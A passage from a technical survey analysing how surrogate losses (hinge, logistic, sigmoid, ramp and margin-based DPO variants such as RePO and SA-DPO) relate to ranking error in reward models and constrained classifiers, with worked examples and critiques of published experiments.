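If both kinds of mistake count equally, the best rule approves the low and high bands and is wrong 36% of the time. The regulation forbids that rule, which leaves four options. For each option, the table gives the error rate and the lowest surrogate risk achievable with scores between −1 and 1 whose signs match its decisions.

| Bands approved | Error rate | Hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
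| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 0.88 | 0.681 | 0.988 |
| High | 44% | 0.80 | 0.665 | 0.971 |
| Middle and high | 56% | 0.92 | 0.677 | 0.983 |
| All | 48% | 0.84 | 0.660 | 0.967 |

Approving only the high band gives the fewest errors and the lowest hinge risk, but the logistic, exponential and squared risks are lowest when the lender approves everyone.

Those two options differ only in the low and middle bands. The majority's lead θ is 0.4 in the low band and 0.2 in the middle one, so a wrong decision on a low-band applicant adds twice as much expected error. But the middle band has three times as many applicants, so getting it right matters more overall. The hinge loss keeps the two-to-one ratio and therefore also favors the middle band. Under the logistic loss, a wrong sign raises the expected loss by at least 0.082 per applicant in the low band and 0.020 in the middle one.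 That ratio is about four to one, which outweighs the difference in numbers and favors the low band.

The proof generalizes this comparison. When one allowed set of decisions replaces another, each input whose decision changes adds its lead θ, weighted by its frequency, to the error rate if the new decision is worse and subtracts it if the new decision is better. The lowest surrogate risk changes in the same way, but with ψ(θ) in place of θ, where ψ is the transform from calibration theory. If ψ(θ) is a constant times θ, the two risks therefore rank all sets of decisions the same way, whatever the data. If the ratio of ψ(θ) to θ varies, two inputs with different ratios can be given frequencies that make the rankings disagree.

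A convex loss can meet this condition only if it falls in a straight line through zero until it reaches its minimum. That makes it a hinge loss, up to scale, over the scores that matter. The paper's abstract describes hinge losses as the only surrogates that work, but this is true only among convex surrogates. The sigmoid loss is not convex and also meets the condition, because φ(a) + φ(−a) is constant.

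For the hinge loss, Kitagawa and colleagues also obtain an inequality that the classical theory lacks. For any function in the class,

error rate − lowest error rate in the class ≤ hinge risk − lowest hinge risk in the class.

Both sides of the inequality are now excesses over the lowest risk in the class, so a function with nearly the lowest hinge risk in the class is nearly as accurate as the best allowed rule.

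Minimizing any other calibrated loss finds the best decisions overall under a stronger assumption, that the allowed decisions include them. No other kind of realizability is needed, because the scores can take their ideal values once their signs are right. A reward model's scores can't vary that freely. In the 60–60–99 example, some scores put all three pairs in the majority's order, but minimizing the logistic loss led to a different order.

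### Restricting the form of the function

The class of all functions with allowed signs is awkward to search because it isn't convex. Suppose one function scores the low, middle and high bands 1, 0.1 and 1, and another scores them −0.1, −1 and 1. Both give allowed decisions, but their average scores the bands 0.45, −0.45 and 1, which isn't allowed because it approves the low band and rejects the middle one.

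Even the hinge loss can fail when the lender uses a smaller, convex class. Suppose scores must stay between −1 and 1 and either rise in a straight line across the bands or stay level. Some of these lines approve only the high band, so the class still contains the best allowed decisions. But all the lines that do this have a hinge risk above 1, while a constant score of 1 has a hinge risk of 0.96, so a lender who minimizes the hinge loss approves everyone.

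To see which smaller classes are safe, consider what happens when the lender moves the threshold for approval. Let E(t) be the error rate from approving everyone whose score is at least t. For scores between −1 and 1, the hinge loss is just 1 − u, and the hinge risk equals

∫ E(t) dt, with t running from −1 to 1.

The hinge risk is therefore twice the average error rate over all thresholds. A constant score of 1 approves everyone at every threshold, so its error rate is always 48% and its hinge risk is 2 × 0.48 = 0.96. The line with scores −1, 0 and 1 approves the middle and high bands at half the thresholds and only the high band at the other half. Its average error rate is 50%, so its hinge risk is 1.

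Kitagawa and colleagues call a smaller class a classification-preserving reduction if minimizing the hinge risk over it always gives the lowest error rate that the allowed decisions permit. (The definition covers every distribution for which a best allowed set of decisions exists.) They prove that two conditions are enough:

- For every function in the class, the decisions at every threshold above −1 are allowed.
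- For every allowed set of decisions, the class contains the function that equals 1 on the approved inputs and −1 on the rest.

Under the first condition, every function's average error rate is at least the lowest allowed error rate, so its hinge risk is at least twice that rate. The second condition ensures that some function in the class reaches this bound. Every minimizer must then have the lowest allowed error rate at almost every threshold. It must also have that rate at a threshold of zero, because a higher error rate there would also occur at thresholds just below zero and raise the average.

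The straight lines meet the first condition but not the second, because a line cannot jump from −1 to 1 between the middle and high bands. The class of all non-decreasing functions between −1 and 1 meets both. If the lender raises the threshold on such a function, it still never approves a band while rejecting a higher one, and a function that jumps from −1 to 1 is non-decreasing. In the example, the lowest hinge risk in this class is 0.88, with scores of −1, −1 and 1, so the lender approves only the high band.

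This class is also convex, so a linear program can find the scores that minimize the hinge loss on a dataset. But the paper's bound on the excess error shrinks slowly as the number of examples, n, grows. With d ≥ 3 features, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/d), so halving it with five features takes 32 times as many examples.

The guarantee also requires an exact minimum. Suppose two bands are equally common, and everyone in the lower one repays while nobody in the higher one does. Under the regulation, the lowest possible error rate is 50%, from approving everyone or no one, and the lowest hinge risk is 1. Scores of −0.01 for the lower band and 0.01 for the higher have a hinge risk of 1.01 but get every applicant wrong. The inequality for the larger class therefore doesn't carry over to the smaller one, and training that stops just short of the minimum may do badly. The lender could partly repair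 this by choosing a threshold on held-out data. By the threshold formula, the hinge risk is twice the average error rate across thresholds, so some threshold must have an error rate of at most 50.5%.

Kitagawa and colleagues extend their results to mistakes with unequal costs and apply them to a US job-training experiment. They fitted a rule for offering training to data on 6,917 applicants, requiring it to favour people with less education and lower past earnings. On another 2,306 applicants, the rule's estimated gain was $626 per person after costs (95% confidence interval −$618 to $1,869), compared with $67 for offering training to everyone. The method is practical with two features, but the experiment can't establish that the rule is better than offering it to everyone.

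### Which reward classes qualify

For a reward model, a pair of responses takes the place of an applicant, and the decision is whether the first response is better. The allowed decisions are those consistent with some ranking of the responses. If a model could give each pair any number between −1 and 1, as long as the signs were consistent with a ranking, minimizing the hinge loss would find the best ranking. But a reward model's output for a pair is the difference between two scores, which restricts its functional form however large the network is.

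Both conditions fail even with three responses. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the differences are 0.5 for A–B, 0.5 for B–C and 1 for A–C. At a threshold of 0.75, the model ranks A above C, but it ranks B above A and C above B because those two differences are below the threshold. These rankings form a cycle, so no single order can match them all. The second condition would require a difference of 1 on all three pairs, which no scores can produce.

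The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so this doesn't prove that the hinge loss fails. The earlier example with Bradley-Terry strengths of 3, 2 and 1 does prove it, because minimizing the hinge loss there tied A with B.

This also explains why the hinge loss fails in bipartite ranking despite the favourable theorem. The theorem concerns the error rate on separate inputs, each of which can have a score of 1 or −1 regardless of the others. Bipartite ranking concerns AUC, and its functions are differences between scores. These differences can match the ideal ones for the logistic loss but generally not for the hinge loss, so the same problem is realizable for the logistic loss and misspecified for the hinge loss.

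Fixed features restrict the form further. In the one-feature length example, a model with free magnitudes could give the 50-word pairs a difference of 1 and the padded pairs a difference just below zero. Its average hinge loss would be about 0.1, compared with 0.9 for the opposite signs, so training would produce the better ranking. A linear reward can't produce these differences, because its difference for the padded pairs is always 20 times as large as for the 50-word pairs and has the opposite sign.

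No other convex class is likely to solve the general problem. If a computer could quickly minimize the hinge loss over some classification-preserving reduction, it could also quickly find the best order, which is an NP-hard problem.

Some narrower designs do qualify:

- Labellers could compare every response with one fixed reference answer to the same prompt. If the reference has a score of zero, the score difference is just the other response's score. A reward between −1 and 1 that never falls when a graded criterion such as accuracy improves then meets both conditions, provided that training can reach every such function. It would show which responses beat the reference, but not necessarily how those responses compare with each other.
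- A judge that reads both responses could base its output on the differences between their grades. It qualifies if it can be any function between −1 and 1 that never falls when one of those differences rises. But its preferences may contain cycles, and it gives no single score for later training to raise.

Both designs need a small number of criteria because the data they require grows so quickly with d. They are far from practical for a reward model with thousands of learned features.

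An ordinary reward model can come close to meeting the conditions if the developer squashes its score difference Δr with the function tanh(kΔr). When k is large, almost every pair gets a value near 1 or −1, and most thresholds on the squashed value correspond to a score difference near zero. The hinge loss then becomes

1 − tanh(kΔr) = 2σ(−2kΔr),

which is a sigmoid loss. Convexity is lost in the process.

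### When the features are evenly spread

The other way to get a guarantee is to assume more about the data. Talwar's result on flipped labels, described in the last section, requires each class to be nearly isotropic (spread equally in all directions) and log-concave. Log-concave means that the logarithm of the density is a concave function, as it is for a Gaussian, which rules out separate clusters and heavy tails. (The theorem also allows each class to be a mixture of a few such distributions.)

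Behind this result is a more general condition. Scale the feature differences to have length at most 1, and suppose that some linear rule ranks all the clean pairs correctly with margin γ. Let ν be the fraction of corrupted pairs among n in total. Let S be the length of the longest vector that anyone could make by adding up the feature differences of some of the corrupted pairs, each signed by its label. Minimizing the hinge loss with a suitable limit on the weights then ranks nearly all clean pairs correctly if

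(1 − ν)ργn > 2S.

Here ρ measures how crowded the clean data are. For any direction of the weights, nearly every clean pair must score close to at least a fraction ρ of the clean pairs. Talwar calls this the dense pancakes condition because pairs with nearly the same score lie in a thin slab.

If the trained model misranks a clean pair, it also gives low score differences to the other pairs in that slab. All of these pairs have a positive hinge loss, and their gradients pull the weights towards the good rule. When the inequality holds, the gradients from the corrupted pairs are too weak to balance this pull, so the weights can't be at a minimum. Unlike the margin bound of Ben-David and colleagues, this argument doesn't need the average loss to be low.

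Evenly spread features keep S small. A typical feature difference has a component of only about 1/√d in any given direction, so S is roughly νn/√d, even if an adversary chooses which labels to flip. Ignoring constants, the condition becomes

ν/(1 − ν) < ργ√d/2.

This is why a margin of order 1/√d is enough. With 4,096 features, 1/√d is about 0.016, which is a modest requirement.

The one-feature example is the opposite extreme. Its 50-word pairs are all alike, so ρ = 1, and their margin is γ = 0.05. The padded pairs, 10% of the total, all pull in the same direction, so S = 0.1n. The left side of the general condition is then 0.045n and the right side is 0.2n, so the condition fails. It would hold only if fewer than about 2% of the pairs were padded.

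Talwar distinguishes corrupted labels from a misspecified model, where the goal is a low error rate on all the data. The theorem can tolerate a little misspecification, because clean pairs that violate the margin can count as corrupted. But counting them this way leaves less room for labels that are actually corrupted, and the guarantee no longer covers these clean pairs. Preference datasets may contain many such pairs, since any two responses of nearly equal quality violate the margin. A developer would need to measure the spread of the feature differences and the share of pairs near a tie before relying on this result.

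### RePO and the convex-envelope argument

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, make a more direct case for the hinge loss in preference optimization. They start from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. Let M be the average log-probability per token of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. SimPO applies the logistic loss to β(M − γ), where γ is now a target for M. RePO minimizes

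max(0, γ − M),

which is a hinge loss with its kink at γ. Neural-network researchers call the function max(0, z) a ReLU, which gives the method its name.

RePO is a limiting case of SimPO. Apart from an overall factor of β, SimPO's gradient weights each pair by σ(β(γ − M)). As β grows, this weight approaches 1 for pairs whose margin M is below the target γ and 0 for pairs above it, which are RePO's weights.

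Wu and colleagues also claim that the ReLU loss is the convex envelope of the 0-1 loss and inherits its global optimum. The convex envelope of a function is the largest convex function that never exceeds it. For the 0-1 loss, it depends on the range of score differences. Over the whole real line the envelope is zero everywhere, because a convex function that never exceeds 1 there must be constant. If the score difference u lies between −b and b, the envelope is max(0, −u/b), which is a ReLU. On a single pair, any correctly signed difference minimizes both functions. (A tie also minimizes the envelope, but a positive target γ removes that solution.)

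The claim fails when averaging over pairs that share parameters, because an average of envelopes is generally not the envelope of the average. In the one-feature example, with the weight w between −b and b and a tie counted as half an error, the ranking error is 90% for negative w and 10% for positive w. Its convex envelope falls in a straight line from 0.9 at w = −b to 0.1 at w = 0 and then stays flat, so minimizing it would never give a negative weight. The average of the separate envelopes is 0.045 at w = −b, zero at w = 0 and 0.1 at w = b, so its minimum is at w = 0, where every pair is tied. Adding a target γ moves the minimum to w = −γ, where the model ranks 90% of the pairs wrongly.

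The envelope of the average would have the right minimum, but developers have no efficient way to compute it in general, because minimizing it would solve the NP-hard problem of finding the lowest ranking error. The RePO loss is also not convex in a language model's parameters.

RePO's experiments test whether the loss trains good chat models, which doesn't depend on the envelope argument. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Llama3-8B and Gemma2-9B on the same preference data as SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a baseline model, RePO had win rates of 51.1% with Llama and 66.6% with Gemma. SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10 and reached about RePO's level, as its limiting behaviour would suggest.

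Raising the target γ kept increasing the average value of M on the training pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell. In one run, the share of pairs above the target, which no longer affect training, grew from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400. The researchers regard this as useful filtering that limits overfitting. They also propose a variant, RePO++, that keeps the cutoff but restores SimPO's unequal weights for the pairs below it.

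RePO is worth trying in practice because it matches SimPO with one fewer setting to tune. But a win rate measures the quality of generated answers, so it can't show whether training with either loss produced the policy with the fewest misranked pairs.

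## Consistency bounds for restricted classes and the role of margins

The classical theorem compares a trained reward model with the best of all functions, even if the reward class contains nothing like that function. A developer would rather know how close the model is to the best ranker in its own class. *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2022) proposed such bounds for classification, and Mohri and Zhong applied them to reward models and DPO. H is the set of functions that training can choose from, which here is the reward class.

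### What the bounds compare

Let E(r) be the ranking error of a reward r and L(r) its surrogate risk. Let E* and L* be the lowest values of each in the reward class. An H-consistency bound has the form

[E(r) − E*] + M_E ≤ Γ([L(r) − L*] + M_L)

and must hold for every r in the class. The brackets contain the excess risks within the class. Γ is a concave, non-decreasing function that depends on the loss and the class, and M_E and M_L are the minimizability gaps.

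Each pair has a lowest expected loss that any reward in the class can attain on that pair alone, and M_L is L* minus the average of these losses over all pairs. This gap is never negative, because L* requires one reward for all pairs, while the average can use a different reward for each. M_E is calculated the same way, with the ranking error in place of the loss.

The length example shows how large a gap can be. A large positive weight gives the 50-word pairs almost no logistic loss, and a large negative weight does the same for the padded pairs, so the average loss approaches zero if the weight can be chosen separately for each pair. With one weight for all pairs, the lowest logistic risk in the class is 0.68, so M_L is 0.68, and the lowest ranking error is 10%, so M_E is 0.10.

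The proof works pair by pair, like the proof of the classical theorem, but it measures each excess from the best value the class attains on that pair.

E* cancels from the bound because it is subtracted once and added back inside M_E, and L* cancels in the same way. Both sides therefore compare r with a benchmark that can use a different reward function for each pair, rather than with the best single ranker in the class. If the class can produce any score difference on any single pair, this benchmark is as good as the best of all functions, and the bound restates the classical theorem.

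The new bounds improve on the classical theorem when scores are limited. Suppose labellers always agree and the architecture keeps score differences between −1 and 1. If some reward scores every preferred response 1 higher than the alternative, its logistic risk is 0.313, the lowest in the class on every pair, so M_L is zero. The class-specific bound then guarantees that any reward with this risk ranks every pair correctly. The classical theorem measures the excess risk from zero, so it allows a ranking error of up to 75%. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) makes the same general point, that the surrogate's gap is at most its approximation error and can be strictly smaller.

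### A gap that training cannot reduce

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds*, split the bound into a part that training can reduce and a part that it cannot:

E(r) − E* ≤ Γ(L(r) − L*) + [Γ(M_L) − M_E].

Better training shrinks the first term but not the second, which depends only on the class and the distribution of comparisons. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) describes this gap as something "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". If it is large, the bound may guarantee very little even at the exact minimum of the surrogate.

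The table applies the bound to four earlier examples, assuming that training has reached the lowest logistic risk. Ties count as half an error.

| Example | M_E | M_L (nats) | Largest excess ranking error the bound allows | Actual excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley-Terry strengths 3, 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60–60–99 preferences | 0 | 0.097 | 43 points | 7 points |
| Two-thirds cycle | 11 points | 0.057 | 22 points | 6 points |
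| Response length as the only feature | 10 points | 0.68 | 90 points | 80 points |

The bound holds in every row but is informative only in the first, where the reward class contains the ideal scores. Extra features could remove the gap in the length example, but not in the second and third rows, where every response already has its own score and the gap comes from preferences that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

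A positive gap also explains why calibration within a class isn't always enough. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues note in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* that pair-by-pair calibration within a class is necessary but not always sufficient for consistency within it. It is sufficient if the minimizability gaps are zero.

The gaps also complicate comparisons between losses. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) prove in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* that Γ grows like a square root near zero for smooth convex losses such as the logistic. For piecewise-linear losses such as the hinge, it grows linearly, which gives a tighter bound for the same small excess. But the two losses can have different gaps on the same data. With Bradley-Terry strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the logistic gap is zero and the hinge gap is 0.067. The hinge bound then allows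 6.7 percentage points of excess error, and the hinge minimizer reaches that limit if the tie between A and B is broken in favor of B.

### One pair that defeats every uniform bound

Awasthi and colleagues studied linear classifiers with a constant term of size up to B, and their bound for the hinge loss multiplies the excess risk by 1/min(B, 1). The bound depends on B because an input whose features are all zero gets its whole score from the constant. A reward model compares two responses by subtracting their scores, so the constant cancels. This is equivalent to setting B to zero, which makes the coefficient infinite.

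Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Ranking with Abstention*, proved that no useful bound of this kind exists for ranking with common function classes, and Mohri and Zhong adapted the proof to preference data. Their theorem needs a reward class that contains the zero reward and has two other properties:

- **Equicontinuity:** for every ε > 0, there is a prompt with two different responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every reward in the class.
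- **Regularity:** for any pair, some reward in the class ranks it correctly, whichever response is better.

Suppose the bound holds on every distribution for some function Γ that is continuous at zero. Take a distribution with only one pair, whose scores differ by less than ε under every reward, and suppose all labellers prefer the second response. Both gaps are zero because there is only one pair. The zero reward ties the responses, and Mohri and Zhong count a tie as preferring the first, so its ranking error is 1. Some other reward has an error of 0.

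These two rewards have nearly the same logistic loss. With ε = 0.01, the zero reward has a loss of 0.693 and no reward in the class has a loss below 0.688. The zero reward's excess loss is therefore at most 0.005, so Γ(0.005) is at least 1. Repeating the argument with smaller ε shows that Γ is at least 1 at 0 and everywhere else. Since a ranking error cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous.

How ties are counted matters little. If a tie counts as half an error, the zero reward gives only Γ ≥ 1/2, the constant Mao and colleagues obtain for bipartite ranking. But the class also contains a reward that ranks the pair in the wrong order by a small amount. Its error is 1 under any convention and its excess loss also approaches zero, so using it in place of the zero reward restores the stronger result.

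### What the theorem implies for a fixed dataset

Mohri and Zhong claim more in their abstract than the theorem proves, namely that training can reduce the surrogate loss to zero and leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. This is true of the excess loss but not of the loss, because the ranking error is never more than the logistic risk divided by log 2. A loss near zero therefore guarantees few mistakes. The misleading reward in the proof has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693, which is the same as that of a model that gives every response the same reward.

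The proof shows only that near-minimizers can rank badly, even though the class contains a perfect ranker and both gaps are zero. The exact minimizer ranks the single pair correctly, because the reward with the largest correct score difference has the lowest loss. The length example is worse because its exact minimizer ranks 90% of the pairs wrongly.

The proof also relies on choosing a pair after Γ is fixed, whereas a real dataset has a fixed list of pairs. If 2% of them are almost impossible to separate, those pairs add at most 2 percentage points to the ranking error. The theorem rules out a single guarantee that covers all datasets, but a particular dataset may still have a good one.

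It is also doubtful that language models satisfy the equicontinuity assumption exactly. Mohri and Zhong argue that these models do because they represent continuous mappings, but the assumption requires the same ε to work for every reward in the class, which continuity of each network doesn't guarantee. Mao and colleagues ensure this by limiting the size of the weights. If training can multiply any reward by any positive number, every score difference can grow without limit and the assumption fails. It also fails if prompts and responses have a maximum length, because there are then finitely many pairs and, by regularity, for each pair some reward separates it by a positive amount. A uniform bound can exist in that case, although its coefficient may be too large to be useful.

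Mao and colleagues' own remedy is to let the ranker abstain, at a penalty c, when two inputs are within a distance γ of each other. For linear rewards with weights of size at most W, the coefficient in the hinge bound is then 1/min(Wγ, 1). They tested abstention by training a network with the exponential loss to rank CIFAR-10 images by class label. Without abstention, it misranked 8.33% of test pairs. With c = 0.1, abstaining within a distance of 0.7 reduced the average penalty to 8.25%, and abstaining within 0.9 raised it to 8.54%. The improvement is smaller than the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 0.15 points without abstention), so close pairs did little harm in this experiment.

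### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong propose a margin instead. In the strict version, every reward in the class must separate any two responses to a prompt by at least γ, and the class must also contain rewards that separate each pair by exactly γ in each direction. Ranking a pair against the majority preference then raises the expected loss by at least θ[φ(−γ) − φ(γ)], where θ is the majority's lead. This gives a linear bound with coefficient 1/[φ(−γ) − φ(γ)].

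For DPO, let u be the difference between the two log-probability ratios before multiplication by β, so that φ(u) = log(1 + e^(−βu)). The bracket becomes

log[(1 + e^(βγ)) / (1 + e^(−βγ))] = βγ,

and the coefficient is 1/(βγ). With β = 0.1 and γ = 5 it equals 2, so if the gaps are zero, an excess loss of 0.01 nats allows only 2 points of excess ranking error.

Almost no neural reward model could meet this requirement. Mohri and Zhong point out that if the model prefers y for one prompt and y' for another, and one prompt can change continuously into the other, then the score difference must pass through zero on the way. The requirement also limits how many different responses a prompt can have. If scores lie between 0 and 100 and γ is 1, the limit is 101.

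They therefore move the margin into the loss, replacing φ(u) with φ(u − γ). The new loss is still convex and penalizes correct pairs that fall short of the target. Its bound is

[E(r) − E*] + M_E ≤ [L_γ(r) − L_γ* + M_γ] / φ(−γ) + A_γ,

where L_γ is the risk under the shifted loss, L_γ* is its lowest value in the class and M_γ is its minimizability gap. The last term, A_γ, is the margin approximation gap. It equals the average of the lowest shifted losses attainable on each pair, divided by φ(−γ), minus the same average for the ranking error.

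Most of these terms cancel, leaving

E(r) ≤ L_γ(r) / φ(−γ).

This follows from the fact that a suitably scaled surrogate lies above the 0-1 loss. The same argument works with no margin and gives the log 2 bound, so the theorem is correct but doesn't show that a margin is needed. The margin doesn't help in the single-pair example either. With a logistic loss, γ = 1 and ε = 0.01, A_γ is at least 0.99, so the bound is still useless.

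Disagreement between labellers weakens it further. Suppose they split 70–30 on every pair and the model can produce any score difference. Without a margin, the lowest upper bound on the ranking error is 88%. A margin of 1 reduces it to 84%, and larger margins bring it closer to 60% but never below, although the best possible error is 30%. The margin also distorts the predicted probabilities. With γ = 1, the best score difference rises from 0.85 to 1.43, which corresponds to a preference of 81% instead of 70%. A margin has no effect under the exponential loss because it multiplies every loss by the same factor.

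Mohri and Zhong call a margin necessary for consistency, but another theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which the plain DPO loss suffices. The dataset must be finite and have labels that never conflict, and the policy must be able to rank every pair correctly and scale up its logits. Under these conditions, reducing the loss to zero reduces the ranking error to zero.

### Scaling the margin with semantic distance

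A fixed margin asks the model to separate a paraphrase from the original as widely as a good answer from a bad one. Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO), Mohri and Zhong's proposed alternative, uses a margin proportional to the distance Δ(y, y') between the two responses. With u as before, its loss on a pair is

−log σ(βu − τΔ(y, y')),

where τ sets the overall size of the margins. In their main experiments, Δ is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' text embeddings. They also suggest edit distance for code, or the difference between two scores from a stronger reward model.

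The theorem for SA-DPO covers a slightly different loss, which weights each pair by 1/φ(−margin), a factor that SA-DPO omits. For the logistic loss, this weight is 1.44 at a margin of zero and 0.62 at a margin of 1.4, so pairs of similar responses count for less in SA-DPO than in the theorem's loss. The paper also claims that the coefficient for a uniform margin becomes very large when some responses are nearly identical, but for the logistic loss it never exceeds 1.44.

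The case for SA-DPO therefore depends on whether semantic distance is a good guide to how far apart two scores should be. It probably is for paraphrases. But a missing "not" or a wrong digit can ruin an answer while barely changing its embedding, and SA-DPO would require only a small margin in those cases.

### The experiments

In the first experiment, a stress test on synonyms, Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 pairs of responses with the same meaning and nearly the same wording. Over five runs, DPO finished with an average training loss of 0.170 and SA-DPO with 0.003. They conclude that DPO stalls because it tries to enforce a margin between identical answers.

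That explanation is hard to accept. Standard DPO has no explicit margin, and SA-DPO ended with a far larger separation between the synonyms (6.3 compared with 1.7), not a relaxed one. Adding a non-negative margin also cannot lower the loss at given scores, so if both methods used the same β, SA-DPO's final policy would have had a DPO loss of at most 0.003 too. In that case, DPO's objective had a much better solution that training had not reached, which suggests slow optimization rather than a flaw in the loss.

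The second experiment compared losses on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. With a target margin of 1 and few trainable parameters, the final ranking accuracies were 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for the squared loss of IPO and 99.7% for a cubic hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u)³.

Mohri and Zhong don't state whether these pairs were held out, but they were almost certainly training pairs. Labellers often disagree, and no model could match 99.7% of new labels unless the labels had almost no noise. On training pairs, the result shows that the cubic loss fits the given labels faster or more completely, including any that are wrong. Part of the difference may come from the size of the gradients. At a tie, with γ = 1 and β = 1, the slope of the cubic loss is 12 and that of the logistic loss 0.73, so the same learning rate can mean much larger steps.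 (An optimizer that rescales gradients would reduce this effect.)

The remaining accuracies were measured on test pairs. The researchers split each test set at the median semantic distance between responses, and for UltraFeedback they also reported results on a hard subset, the 20% most ambiguous pairs. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla's DPO-Mix-7k, with five runs each.

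| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback, distinct half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, hard subset | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct half | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, similar half | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO is ahead in every row, but its 11-point gain over DPO on the hard subset is difficult to reconcile with its 1.8-point gain on the similar half. If the hard subset is the most similar fifth of all the test pairs, it makes up 40% of that half. The averages then imply that accuracy on the other 60% fell from about 80% with DPO to 76% with SA-DPO. If the hard subset is only a fifth of the similar half, accuracy on the rest of that half barely changed.

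The comparison with SimPO doesn't isolate the effect of the adaptive margin, because SimPO has a fixed margin but also drops the reference policy. The researchers tuned SimPO's margin on validation data but fixed β at 1, whereas Wu and colleagues found that SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10. A fairer test would compare SA-DPO with DPO plus a fixed margin equal to SA-DPO's average margin.

To evaluate generated text, Mohri and Zhong had the Qwen models answer 200 prompts in the style of MT-Bench and used PairRM, a model trained to compare answers, to pick the better answer to each. SA-DPO won 58.5% of the comparisons with DPO. The 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%, so SA-DPO is probably better as measured by PairRM, but the advantage could be small.

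### Heavier tails and outlying errors

Mohri and Zhong also recommend losses with heavier tails, which rise faster as a pair becomes more badly misranked. Earlier worst-case results suggest the opposite, because large violations did more harm with the squared and exponential losses than with the hinge loss.

Their argument concerns models that cannot produce a score difference larger than some limit K. When the target margin γ exceeds K, even a perfect ranker pays a penalty on every pair. They compare losses by the ratio

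φ(K − γ) / φ(−γ),

which they call the margin-capacity profile. It is the upper bound on the ranking error that the shifted loss gives for a reward that ranks every pair correctly by exactly K. For the polynomial hinge loss max(0, 1 − u)^k, the ratio is (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k, so it falls as the power k rises.

With K = 1 and γ = 2, the bound is 67% for the hinge loss, 62% for the logistic, 44% for the squared hinge and 30% for the cubic hinge. The reward is the same in all four cases, and its true ranking error is zero. The comparison therefore shows which loss gives the tightest bound for a perfect ranker, but not which loss would lead training to find one.

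The advantage disappears when labellers disagree. If they split 70–30 on every pair, the lowest bounds under the same limits are 87% for the hinge, 86% for the logistic, 84% for the squared hinge and 88% for the cubic hinge. The cubic hinge goes from the best bound to the worst because the minority's votes now count as violations, and it penalizes them most heavily.

Large violations can also lead training to select a different reward. Suppose the class contains two rewards, and training can multiply each by any positive number. The first ranks 99% of the pairs correctly with a score difference of 1, and the other 1% incorrectly with a difference of 10. The second ranks 80% of the pairs correctly, and its score difference is 1 on every pair. The table gives the lowest average loss each reward can reach through scaling.

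| Loss | Reward with 1% errors | Reward with 20% errors | Selected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | 0.11 | 0.40 | 1% errors |
| Logistic | 0.32 | 0.50 | 1% errors |
| Squared hinge | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1% errors |
| Cubic hinge | 0.76 | 0.71 | 20% errors |

Minimizing the cubic loss selects the reward with twenty times as many errors, because avoiding a few extreme violations lowers the loss more than correcting many small ones.

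The two results differ in whether one reward can rank every labelled pair correctly. Mohri and Zhong assume that it can, so the only problem is margins that are too small, and a steep loss does no harm. In the worst-case results, even the best reward leaves some pairs badly misranked, and a steep loss gives those pairs more influence. A large model can come close to the first situation on its training set by memorizing the labels, which would explain the cubic loss's 99.7% on HH-RLHF. It cannot come close on new comparisons, since even InstructGPT's trained labellers disagreed with each other more than a quarter of the time.

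## Ramp, sigmoid and other bounded losses

In the length example, a few padded pairs outweigh many ordinary ones because no useful convex loss can limit the cost of a single error. Two standard losses give up convexity in return for a cap. With u as the score difference on a labelled pair and T > 0 as a temperature, they are

sigmoid loss = 1 / (1 + e^(u/T))

ramp loss = min(1, max(0, ½ − u/(2T))).

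The ramp and sigmoid losses are near 1 for a badly misranked pair, ½ for a tie and near 0 for a clearly correct pair, and they approach the 0-1 loss as T falls. At T = 1 the ramp loss is half the hinge loss, capped at 1. *Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine* (2019) explains that the cap prevents a noisy example from influencing the solution more than any other misclassified one.

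In the length example, a weight of w = 100 gives the 50-word pairs a score difference of 5 and the padded pairs a difference of −100. The padded pairs are 10% of the total, so they add 10 to the average logistic loss but only 0.1 to the average sigmoid loss (with T = 1), which totals 0.106. No negative weight brings the sigmoid loss below 0.48, so its minimum lies at large positive weights, which rank 90% of the pairs correctly.

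The cap also fixes the four-pair example with 10% of labels flipped. As the reward becomes a larger multiple of the first feature, the average sigmoid loss approaches 0.1. No reward can get below that, because 10% of the labels on every pair are wrong.

Capping the loss does little, however, if the temperature is high compared with the scores. The sigmoid loss is almost a straight line near zero, so small score differences never reach the flat part. Suppose w must lie between −5 and 5 in the length example. With T = 1, the lowest sigmoid loss is 0.484, at w = −1.9, and the model ranks 90% of the pairs wrongly. With T = 0.1, the lowest loss is 0.168, at w = 5.

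### How closely sigmoid risk tracks ranking error

On a pair with score difference u, the sigmoid loss and the 0-1 loss differ by 1/(1 + e^(|u|/T)). If |u| is at least δ, this is at most e^(−δ/T). If |u| is smaller, the difference is still at most ½. Writing S_T(r) for the average sigmoid loss of a reward r and E(r) for its ranking error, we get

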